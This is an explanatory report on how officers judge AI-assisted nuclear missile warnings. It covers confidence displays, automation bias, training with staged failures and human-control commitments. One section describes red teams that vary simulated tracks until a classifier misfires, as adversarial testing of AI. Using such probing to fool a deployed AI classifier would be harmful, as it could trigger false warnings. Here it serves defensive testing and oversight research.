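A percentage gives more detail than a grade, but people can misread it. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, gave about 60 students an imperfect detector for spotting threats in drone photographs. They told some students either how often its alerts were correct or how often it was right overall. They told others what share of threats it detected and what share of harmless images it cleared. The second group relied on the detector less appropriately and scored lower.

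Detection rates are hard to use because people have to combine them with prevalence. A display should therefore show the chance that the current alarm is correct. Engineers can use past launches to check an estimate of the chance that a track is a missile, but not an estimate of the chance that the country is under attack. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 would have justified a missile score near 100%, even though it was not an attack. The screen should label the score as the chance that the track is a missile, and should not give a percentage for the chance of an attack.

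People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people use an AI's stated confidence to judge whether it was right, and told them the answer after each of 50 trials. When the AI was overconfident, participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten.

Another group had an AI that was more often right when it was less confident. After 30 trials, 44% of this group still judged it correctly no more than 60% of the time. A missile classifier could create a similar problem, because it can give a very high score to an object far outside its training data. Crews could learn how far to trust scores for ordinary launches, but they would rarely get feedback on unfamiliar alarms.

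The score can also affect the officer's report. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) examines how people's confidence in their own judgement moves towards the confidence an AI displays. If this happened in a warning centre, a commander who was given a software confidence score of 97% and a nearly equal one from the officer might count the same evidence twice. The effect of a score on decisions is less clear. In a question-answering task, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

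### Sensor data beside the result

American officers recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing the warnings with sensor data. Officers cannot make this check if their screen shows only the classifier's result.

After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, the US Navy developed a display to help officers under stress. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a design that deliberately left most of the judgement to people. The display showed each aircraft's past path and an arrow showing whether it was climbing or descending, which the Vincennes crew had got wrong.

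Eight expert teams each went through two simulated missions with a prototype display and two without it. With the prototype, they identified more of the important aircraft early, took more of the required defensive actions in time, and spent less time exchanging basic data. The experiment tested the display as a whole, so it does not show which parts helped.

People may not use data even when the screen shows it. The digital-health site DHInsights describes experiments published in July 2026 in which doctors assessed a fictitious treatment for patients whom an AI had misclassified. The doctors tended to trust the AI even when the results contradicted it.

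Showing the data without the machine's answer may help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compares several kinds of AI help in a labelling task. When the AI was wrong, showing its answer with evidence and reasoning cut people's odds of being right by about half, compared with no help. When the answer was left out, the fall was smaller and could have been due to chance. However, the smallest statistically significant fall was 30%, only slightly more than the largest non-significant one, which was 29%.

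How often people check also depends on the system's record. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, found that when the risk was high, people using a system prone to false alarms checked more often, both when the alarm sounded and when it was silent. A filter that removes most false tracks might therefore make crews check less. The procedure could require them to look at the sensor data for every alarm of an attack, which would add little work because such alarms are rare.

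### Judging before the machine does

An officer who records a judgement before seeing the machine's result cannot simply copy it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded their findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer.

The radiologists became more independent, but no better at recognising the AI's mistakes. Independence is still valuable in a warning centre, because a commander can learn more from two separate judgements than from one judgement repeated.

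However, an officer may stick to a wrong first impression. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in a first answer cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. An officer who confidently recorded that nothing was happening might therefore be slow to accept a warning of a real attack.

A practical difficulty is that the crew already knows from the siren that the software has found something. The system could first direct the crew to a track without showing a score or category, then add them after 30 seconds or as soon as the officer had recorded a judgement. The crew would still know that the track was unusual, but not the software's confidence level.

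### Prompts to look for contrary evidence

The Navy's display had a panel that listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft, and the assumptions behind that assessment. For example, an officer might have to assume that an aircraft was armed to treat it as a threat. The panel was meant to help officers notice such assumptions and find ways to test them.

Morrison and colleagues cite research in which naval officers assessed a situation mainly by matching it to past experience. They constructed a new explanation in only 12% of cases, but an alarm with no precedent requires one. In the Navy experiment, officers mostly used the parts of the display that they could read quickly. They thought the evidence panel helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time.

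*A Beautiful Mind* (2025) supports a related approach, in which software gives evidence for and against the person's own hypothesis instead of recommending an answer. Other designs make people stop and think before they can accept advice. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), this reduces overreliance but takes more effort.

A badly designed prompt could make officers dismiss a real attack. A clear radar screen five minutes after the launch of a land-based missile is no evidence against an attack, because the radars cannot detect the missile until about minute ten. The prompt should therefore have officers identify which sensors should have detected the missile by now but have not. Software could use the missile's supposed position to calculate which sensors should have detected it, so officers would not need to work this out under pressure.

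### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A detector for unfamiliar data would be of little use if it checked every track, because fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct in the earlier example. It could be far more useful if it checked only attack alarms. Suppose half of these have unfamiliar causes, and the detector flags 60% of the unfamiliar alarms and 5% of the familiar ones. About 92% of its flags would then be correct.

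That is probably optimistic, because any false track that passes the filter looks like a missile. These tracks might be harder for the detector to recognise as unfamiliar than the average false track.

A real attack could also set off the flag, because the training data contain no examples of hundreds of missiles rising at once and an enemy might use a new type of missile. Crews should take the flag to mean that the classifier's score is unreliable, not that the alarm is false.

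The safest way to convey this may be to remove the score. The classifier would output no decision, and the crew would judge from the sensor data. The crew would no longer see a misleading number, but they would get the least help with the hardest cases.

No experiment described here tested this with warning crews. The nearest evidence comes from *From Text to Trust* (2025), which used an algorithm to adapt the AI analysis that people saw while they predicted incomes and criminal reoffending. People using it nearly always had lower rates of both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice than people using any other design tested. This suggests that showing less can help, but the tasks were very different from missile warning.

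### Do explanations help?

An explanation gives the reasons for a classifier's result, such as a track's rapid climb or the brightness of its plume. In principle, an officer could use it to find a mistake, but the evidence that people do so is weak.

Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes a large experiment with clinicians in 13 American states. Accurate AI advice raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When explanations accompanied the biased advice, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, but this smaller drop could have been due to chance.

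Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 70% to 75%, but people overruled about the same share of wrong advice with explanations (38%) as without them (40%). Explanations led to more correct decisions only because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

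Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites experiments with 301 participants in which longer explanations had this effect and did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Expertise may change the effect of explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* refers to an August 2026 paper on how explanations of skin diagnoses affected clinicians and lay people differently. Warning officers are experts on ordinary launches but, like everyone else, have no expertise in a kind of alarm that has never occurred.

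The most promising explanations describe the software's weaknesses. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which showing where and why an AI might fail improved people's reliance on it more than general explanations did. A missile classifier's display might briefly note that the software had learned from few tracks recorded in low orbit. Keeping the note short also saves time, since a 100-word explanation takes about 25 seconds to read at 240 words a minute.

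### Separate models and separate crews

People may treat agreement between two sources as proof even when the sources are not independent. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants an AI's separate assessments of a car's photographs and its specifications, and the combined result. The same language model produced all the assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

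| The two assessments | Correct advice followed: assessments hidden | Correct advice followed: assessments shown | Wrong advice overruled: hidden | Wrong advice overruled: shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People overruled fewer mistakes when they saw that the two assessments agreed, and seeing a disagreement made almost no difference. The figures for overruled mistakes depend on only eight cars in each row, so they are imprecise. The researchers had also removed the usual link between agreement and accuracy without telling participants, who had good reason to expect it.

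Agreement between satellites and radar is strong evidence if their errors are independent. Designers have to ensure that independence before the screen shows that both have detected a missile, because the experiment suggests that users will not question the agreement. They can use a separate model for each kind of sensor, with different training data and preferably different developers. However, separate models may miss an attack that a combined model would have recognised from two faint signals. Designers can also write a rule for disagreements, for example that nobody may report high confidence if a working radar should have detected the missiles but has not.

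The same reasoning applies to people. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that in routine breast screening, two radiologists typically read the images independently, and disagreements go to arbitration. NORAD and STRATCOM already have separate warning teams, but the teams may see the same computer output.

Suppose a rule requires two crews to agree before a warning is accepted, and each crew would accept a given false alarm 10% of the time and a real attack 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will accept the false alarm only 1% of the time. But both will accept the real attack only about 90% of the time, so the rule nearly doubles the chance of a miss. If a misleading score on both screens causes all the errors, the second crew adds no protection.

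Simply adding people is not enough. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. A second crew would be more useful if it worked from the sensor data alone, without seeing the classifier's result or the first crew's judgement. The crews could work at the same time, so the main delay would come from resolving disagreements.

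### Software that argues for a false alarm

Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposes software that would look for evidence that a nuclear alert was false and present it to decision-makers. He thinks the existing system deals with information overload but does little for leaders who fear starting a nuclear war by mistake. The software would check an alert from several perspectives, not only technical ones, and engineers would train it on past false alerts.

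There is little data for training a model to recognise false alarms. Fewer than ten are well documented, and they have little in common. A model trained on them would be best at recognising old causes, which engineers may already have removed.

Software that searched current records would be more useful. It could compare an alarm with announced rocket launches, objects about to fall from orbit, reported fires, military exercises and recent equipment changes. A search of launch notices could have identified the Norwegian rocket if somebody had entered the notice.

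The strongest objection is that such software could cause leaders to dismiss a true warning. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gives some reason for concern. When an AI wrongly advised clinicians to avoid good treatment plans, the share choosing those plans fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Across all cases, though, advice about what to avoid had little effect.

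Sankaran's examples cannot settle this because both are of people who were right to hold back. He cites Petrov and Leonard Perroots, an American general who did not raise his forces' readiness in 1983 when Soviet forces went on alert during a NATO exercise. Nobody has ever dismissed a real nuclear attack, so there are no examples in which holding back was a mistake.

The danger depends on how often the software finds a harmless explanation for a real attack. Suppose it finds one for 60% of false alarms and 5% of real attacks, and that an alarm initially has a 9% chance of being real. If the software finds an explanation, the chance falls to about 0.8%. If it finds none, the chance rises to about 19%.

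Leaders should become more worried when the software fails to find a harmless explanation for an alarm. If it produced a plausible explanation every time, its explanations would be worthless. An enemy could also exploit the software by attacking during an announced launch or a military exercise, which would provide a harmless explanation. The software should report what it searched for and what it found, and leave the conclusion to people.

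### Tests close to missile warning

No public experiment has tested any of these options with crews judging an alarm of nuclear attack. The closest experiments tested whole displays or different questions. Only six satellite operators tested Ray and colleagues' dashboard for analysing tracks. The Navy experiment included time pressure and ambiguous aircraft, but its teams could respond to a possible threat in other ways before opening fire.

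Cafarelli and Hansman (1998), in *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, tested American F-16 pilots in a realistic simulator with a sensor that warned of incoming missiles. As false alarms became more frequent, pilots reacted more slowly and more missiles hit their aircraft. This is good evidence that false alarms can be dangerous when the right response is to evade immediately. It is less relevant to nuclear warning, where acting on a false alarm could be catastrophic.

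Laboratory results may also change in more realistic conditions. *Systematic analysis of framing bias in missile defense* found that describing the same choice as a gain or a loss affected decisions in a simple choice task, but had a weaker effect when people allocated resources in a missile-defence simulation. Results from studies of used cars and chemical containers are therefore a reason to test a design on warning crews, but not enough reason to adopt it.

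### One unfamiliar alarm under two designs

This example is invented and follows Blair's timetable for land-based missiles. During a week of high tension with Russia, several wildfires burn near a Russian missile field. An error in the software for new low-orbit satellites makes the fires appear to climb and accelerate. Older satellites in high orbit detect the same heat but show that it is not moving.

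| Minute | Plain design | Improved design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A siren sounds. One model has merged all the satellite data, and the screen shows four missiles with a score of 97%. | A signal directs the crew to four heat sources, without a score. |
| 2 | The officer sees merged tracks that look like launches. An attack seems plausible because of the tension. | The officer sees that the sources move in the low-orbit data but not in the high-orbit data, and records "probably not missiles". |
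| 3 | The teams at NORAD and STRATCOM receive the same score. | The low-orbit model gives no score because the tracks are unlike its training data. The high-orbit model classifies them as fires. A search finds fires reported there the day before. |
| 4 | Both teams report high confidence. | One team is ready to report no confidence. The other, working separately from sensor data, is ready to report medium confidence. |
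| 5 | Officers alert the president. | The teams compare their reasons, agree on no confidence and keep watching. |
| 10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president. | The crews wait for the radars. |
| 12 | The radars detect nothing where the missiles should be. Officers tell the president that the alarm is probably false. | The radars detect nothing, which supports the teams' judgement. |

The radars expose the mistake under both designs, but under the plain design the president has by then spent two minutes considering a nuclear response. A supposed attack from a nearby submarine might leave no time for the radar check.

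The improved design works in this case because a second set of satellites was watching the same place. If the low-orbit satellites had been the only source, the crew would have had no score and nothing to compare the tracks with. The crew might then have reported medium confidence, and officers would still have alerted the president.

In a real attack, the extra checks could delay the report from minute four to minute five. If everything that followed also happened a minute later and the deadline stayed the same, the president would have about six minutes to decide instead of seven.

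## How can crews train and be tested for alarms that almost never come?

A good display is of little use to a crew that cannot tell an odd track from an ordinary one. Crews practise this skill by dismissing false tracks, and a filter that removed 80% of them would take away most of that practice. If five crews shared the Space Force's 6,500 monthly tracks equally, the filter would cut the number each crew judges from 1,300 a month to about 260. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) refers to this problem by an older name, the irony of automation, which means that the more capable a system is, the harder it is for people to step in reliably when it fails.

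American officers recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by reading sensor data, and a filter could leave crews less able to do this. It would not reduce their daily practice at judging alarms of an attack on the country, because they have never had any.

### Do people lose skills when software helps them?

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible polyps on the screen. A Polish study published in 2025 compared examinations that 19 doctors did without the software, before and after they began using it routinely. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these unassisted examinations before and 22.4% afterwards.

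The study covered 1,443 examinations. If about half took place in each period, the true fall could be from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. The study only compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could also explain part of the fall.

A larger trial found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

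| Doctors | Before using the software | While using it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no measurable change in either group between the first phase and the last.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27%. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with a drop of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, so a smaller loss of skill remains possible. The Norwegian trial also ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, and the software helps most with small growths. Experienced doctors did no better with the software than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

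Software may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with the software later performed better colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

All these doctors still examined every patient, and the Norwegian ones found polyps in about three out of ten patients. A false-track filter would remove cases altogether, so the loss of skill could be greater in missile warning, though nobody has published a measurement of that loss.

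### Fake targets in real work

Airport screeners also lack practice, because they almost never see a bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners learn whether they spotted it, and the airport records their hit rate. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum.

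Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the fake threats projected into X-ray images of baggage. They then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the fake images. About a third had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may therefore learn to spot bad fakes, which would make 88% too high an estimate of the share of real weapons they would find.

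People find more rare targets after a period in which targets are common. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues with X-ray images of luggage. Only 2% of 1,000 ordinary images contained a target. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images in which half contained a target, and gave feedback only in those blocks. People then missed no more targets in the ordinary images than in the inserted blocks, but they also raised more false alarms and were no better at telling targets from harmless objects.

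Two later studies, of cytologists and airport baggage screeners, found that this ability improved too. But the effect fades within a few dozen images, so crews would need frequent refreshers.

Chen and Howe tested whether one person who saw many inserted targets would do better than two people searching separately, with the same total workload. The insertions raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. When the targets resembled tumours, hits and false alarms both rose, and people's ability to tell images with targets from those without stayed about the same.

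That tradeoff is much riskier in nuclear warning than in cancer screening. Caruso and colleagues explain the effect by suggesting that people who get feedback only during busy periods use those periods to estimate how common targets are. Officers could make the same inference from their exercises.

The bell-curve model of rare targets shows how much the share of real attacks in exercises might matter. Suppose that 9% of alarms are real, both errors are equally bad and the two peaks are three standard deviations apart. An officer with the best threshold would judge about 1% of false alarms to be real and miss 23% of real attacks. If exercises taught the officer to expect half of all alarms to be real, the officer would judge about 7% of false alarms to be real and miss 7% of real attacks. Exercises that contained only false alarms would lead the officer to accept fewer false alarms but miss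 more real attacks.

Examiners have to count both the false alarms a crew accepts and the simulated attacks it rejects. A crew that rejects every false alarm in an exercise has shown very little ability to tell the two apart if it also rejects every simulated attack.

### Keeping practice alarms off the live system

Somebody may mistake test data inserted into a live warning system for a real attack, as happened in 1979 when a test scenario reached NORAD's live displays. A fake bomb image used to test an airport screener stays on that screener's monitor, but a missile warning goes to several command centres at once, and some may start to respond before anyone can withdraw it.

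Crews could also mistake a real attack for a drill. If they received one fake attack alarm a month during live shifts, and the system itself raised one alarm a decade, they would see 120 fake alarms for every unplanned one. They would then have good reason to treat any alarm as a drill.

Inserting single fake tracks is much safer than inserting a simulated attack. If software added 65 fake tracks a month and one in 10,000 leaked to another command centre, a leak would happen about once in 13 years. It would add one more false track to thousands, whereas a leaked simulated attack could repeat the false alarm of 1979.

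The tracks the filter removes may be an even better source of practice. Crews could review them on a separate system that cannot send warnings, with recorded tracks of real missiles mixed in. Reviewing the 5,200 or so tracks removed each month would take about 14 hours at ten seconds each. The review would also help show how often the filter rejects real missiles.

### Practising with a machine that fails

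In a simulator, instructors can stage failures that have never happened, such as a satellite reporting every missile twice or a radar failing just before it was due to confirm an attack.

Variety in training matters because practice on one kind of failure may not carry over to another. Chen and Howe describe another of Wolfe's experiments, in which people found a rare tool more often if a different tool appeared frequently. But seeing a water bottle in 44% of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. By analogy, practising only on false alarms caused by sunlit clouds may not help officers with those caused by a computer fault.

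Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a luggage-screening game and found that detection followed the logarithm of an item's frequency. This means that making an item ten times as common improves detection by the same amount whether it started at one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. If warning crews learn in a similar way, they should benefit more from seeing a few examples of each of many failures than from seeing many examples of one.

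In some exercises, the classifier should give a wrong answer with high confidence. Participants in Tao's study were far less likely to follow an AI adviser's recommendation to launch a nuclear strike after seeing it make one obvious mistake. Explaining the risk in a classroom is probably not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI misled physicians even though they were trained in AI literacy.

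Crews that see the software fail too often in training could learn to ignore it. Exercises should therefore include attacks that seem implausible but that the software detects correctly, such as five missiles aimed at command centres during a calm week.

Crews also need to practise without the software. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recommends that early-warning systems be able to work even if their AI fails or becomes unavailable. A crew used to the filter would suddenly have to handle five times as many tracks without it.

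### Teams that try to fool the classifier

Instructors can only design exercises around failures they can imagine. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, can search more widely. It could vary the speed, brightness and path of simulated harmless objects until the classifier gave one of them a high score, then check whether anything real could produce such a track. Engineers could retrain the classifier on the results, and instructors could use them in exercises.

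Two red teams working separately can estimate how many weaknesses they have both missed. If one finds 20 and the other 15, with ten on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. The teams have found 25 different weaknesses between them, so about five remain undiscovered. If only two were on both lists, the estimate would be 150, with 117 still to find.

Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations, by checking how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. It assumes every weakness is equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate.

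### How many trials are enough?

To show with 95% confidence that a crew accepts fewer than one in 100 false alarms, an examiner would need about 300 trials in which the crew accepts none, by the rule of three. At one trial a week, that would take almost six years. If the crew made one mistake, the examiner would need about 470 trials in total. Even a crew that accepted only one false alarm in 200 would have a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a mistake.

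Thirty crews could split the trials by taking ten each, but the result would describe only the average crew. A crew that accepted one false alarm in five as real would still have an 11% chance of passing all ten.

Tests cannot practically show that crews meet stricter standards. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch. For illustration, if a government wanted crews to accept a false alarm no more than once in 100,000 years, and false alarms came once a decade, crews would have to accept fewer than one in 10,000 of them. Showing that would take about 30,000 trials without a mistake.

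These calculations also assume that future false alarms will resemble the ones in the trials. If 300 trials consist of 30 versions of each of ten failures, the crew has faced only ten different problems. Those ten are not a random sample of everything that could go wrong, because somebody had to think of them. Even if they were, a perfect score would be compatible with the crew being fooled by up to 26% of failure types.

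Examiners can partly make up for this by keeping some failure types secret from instructors and using each only once per crew. Engineers similarly test a classifier on tracks left out of its training.

Small tests can still find bad crews. A crew that accepts 20% of false alarms has a 99% chance of accepting at least one in a test of 20. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts such tests with checklists, on which an auditor might record that an overseer has been trained and knows that people tend to trust AI too much. A checklist is cheaper, but the trial with AI-literate physicians suggests that people can meet both requirements and still follow a wrong answer.

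### What a fail-safe review would examine

Little is public about how any nuclear-armed state trains and certifies its warning crews. The Space Force does not publish how many false alarms its crews face in simulators or how many they accept as real. More is public about how airports test baggage screeners.

Independent reviewers with access to secret material could examine this. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) called for every nuclear-armed state to hold fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are periodic, independent reviews of how well a country's nuclear systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams, who wrote it, argues that three assumptions behind past reviews may no longer hold. The table lists them in the left column, and the other columns suggest how they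 might apply to missile warning.

| Past assumption | Why it may fail in missile warning | What reviewers could check |
|---|---|---|
| Systems behave largely as designed | A retrained classifier may score the same track differently | Whether engineers repeat their tests, and crews retrain, after each update |
| Human judgement remains central | Officers may rely on a score that they have no time to check | How often crews accept wrong results in unannounced simulator exercises |
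| Engineers can adequately test the technology | Nobody has data from a nuclear attack or from unknown failures | Whether examiners use failure types that instructors have not seen |

Williams adds that developers of advanced AI usually know little about how nuclear forces work, and that many people who run those forces or set policy for them know little about advanced AI. A review would need both kinds of expert.

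The United States completed reviews of this kind in 1992 and 2024. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes the 1992 committee's study of weaknesses in the command system and ways to reduce the risk of war through misinterpretation. To stay independent, the committee took briefings from outside experts, used red teams and considered dissenting views. Most of its findings are still secret. The best-documented result is a set of coded locks for submarine missiles, which the United States finished installing in 1996 or 1997. The committee also suggested better personnel reliability standards, but these cover whether staff are fit and trustworthy, not how well they judge an alarm.

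Congress ordered the later review in its defence act for 2022. The Pentagon said the review would cover warning and attack-assessment systems (Andreasen, 2024, *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*). Officials briefed Congress on the results in 2024, but the public record does not show whether the reviewers tested how crews judge false alarms.

A government can review its own systems without negotiating with anyone. Five organisations stress this advantage in the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026). But other countries cannot check whether the government fixed the problems it found. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* lists workshops with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. Russia is not on the list, although its crews also have only minutes to judge a warning.

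Reviews may also be too infrequent. The two American reviews were 32 years apart, but the FORGE warning system may receive new software once or twice a year. Crews would need regular exercises and trials between reviews to reveal a loss of skill or a new weakness in the classifier.

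## What do laws and policies require of the person who judges the warning?

Several governments have promised that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they have published very little about the officer who decides whether a warning is real. None of the laws and declarations described here guarantees that officer a minimum time to judge or access to the sensor data. None requires anyone to test whether the officer can recognise when the software is wrong.

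### American law

Congress addressed AI in nuclear forces in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. The first half of the section states Congress's opinion and creates no duties. Congress thought AI could help secure "early warning networks", and called for "particular care" that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

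The second half is a statement of policy that the use of AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" about using nuclear weapons. Execution begins once the president has decided. In Blair's timetable, that is minute 17 at the earliest, at least 13 minutes after the warning teams state their confidence. The policy therefore protects the role of the people who transmit and carry out a launch order, but not that of the people who judge the alarm.

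Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the section, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section allows AI in early warning while keeping human judgement over critical decisions such as the use of nuclear weapons. That description is more generous than the enacted wording, which is written on the assumption that the president makes the decision to use them and protects only the steps that follow it.

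An older American rule, dual phenomenology, helps the warning officer more, because an inspector could check whether two different kinds of sensor had reported an attack. But a crew could meet the wording of the rule even if a single classifier processed the data from both kinds of sensor, and the crew would then lose much of the protection the rule provides.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

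On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording also appears in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command. This wording covers only the final decision, so a president who launched because of a false alarm that software raised and officers passed on unchecked would still have kept the commitment.

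France and the United Kingdom go further. The resolution quotes their policy of keeping humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" matters because telling a leader that an attack is under way is clearly critical to informing the decision. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review used almost the same words, so American policy was broader on this point two years before Biden met Xi.

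Even this wording leaves room for argument about a false-track filter. If software removes thousands of tracks a month that nobody looks at, no human is involved in those rejections. A government could reply that only the tracks that reach an operator are critical to informing anyone, which would be reasonable if the filter never removed a real missile. The promise also doesn't say how much involvement is enough, so an officer who approves a score after two seconds counts as involved.

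The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, comes closest to describing the officer's difficulty. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand the limits of their systems, to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is voluntary and sets no test of whether the training has worked. The trial with AI-literate physicians gives reason to doubt that such training works. The first version also contained the promise about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but the United States left it out of the revised version in November 2023.

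Russia is not among the countries whose promises the General Assembly noted, or among the nuclear powers that Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, names as having promised human control over a launch. These omissions don't prove that Russia would let software decide. But such a promise might mean little in practice, as Russia's Soviet-era Perimeter system shows. A leader who switched on a semi-automatic system like it in a crisis could claim to have made the decision personally, although the launch would depend on conditions that the system detected later.

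China made its promise jointly with the United States, and that promise does not mention warning. The omission matters more as China moves towards launch on warning.

### The votes at the United Nations

Mexico proposed the resolution that quotes these promises. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes it as the General Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command. The Assembly's disarmament committee adopted it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, including China's. The nine opponents, listed in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic,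 France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the text or abstained.

The General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. On the usual definition, these systems include early warning, so the demand covers much more than control over a launch. The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" this control. To do so properly, a government would have to explain what its officers can see and do. But the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are not binding, and it asked states only to share their methods voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

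The Assembly also worried that AI could shorten the time to respond and distort the conditions in which people decide. It mentioned automation bias only as affecting "training data and algorithmic design". An officer believing a wrong score is a different problem, which better training data would make rarer but not eliminate.

The French and British votes look odd because both countries already had a policy of human involvement in "informing" nuclear decisions. Neither country opposed a wider resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 votes to 5. They therefore probably objected to something in the nuclear text rather than to UN discussion of military AI in general. The United States and Russia opposed both resolutions, and the Arms Control Association attributes both American votes to the same outlook.

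The wider resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. These were the first of their kind under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). The Assembly had also put nuclear command on the agenda for its 2026 session. In November, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, was still promoting his country's initiative, but he described it as a rule that humans must always take part in the decision to use weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). This description is narrower than the text Mexico had proposed a year earlier.

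On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 states committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). At a forum before the conference, speakers warned that AI could leave leaders less time to weigh their options (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

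RSIS sees the 2025 resolution as a useful platform for continuing to discuss the human role. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, stresses the resolution's limits, including rivalry between the major powers and uneven commitments. The votes support the second view for now, because none of the states that could carry out the resolution supported it.

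| Commitment | Does it cover the launch? | Does it cover judging the warning? | Does it set anything measurable? |
|---|---|---|---|
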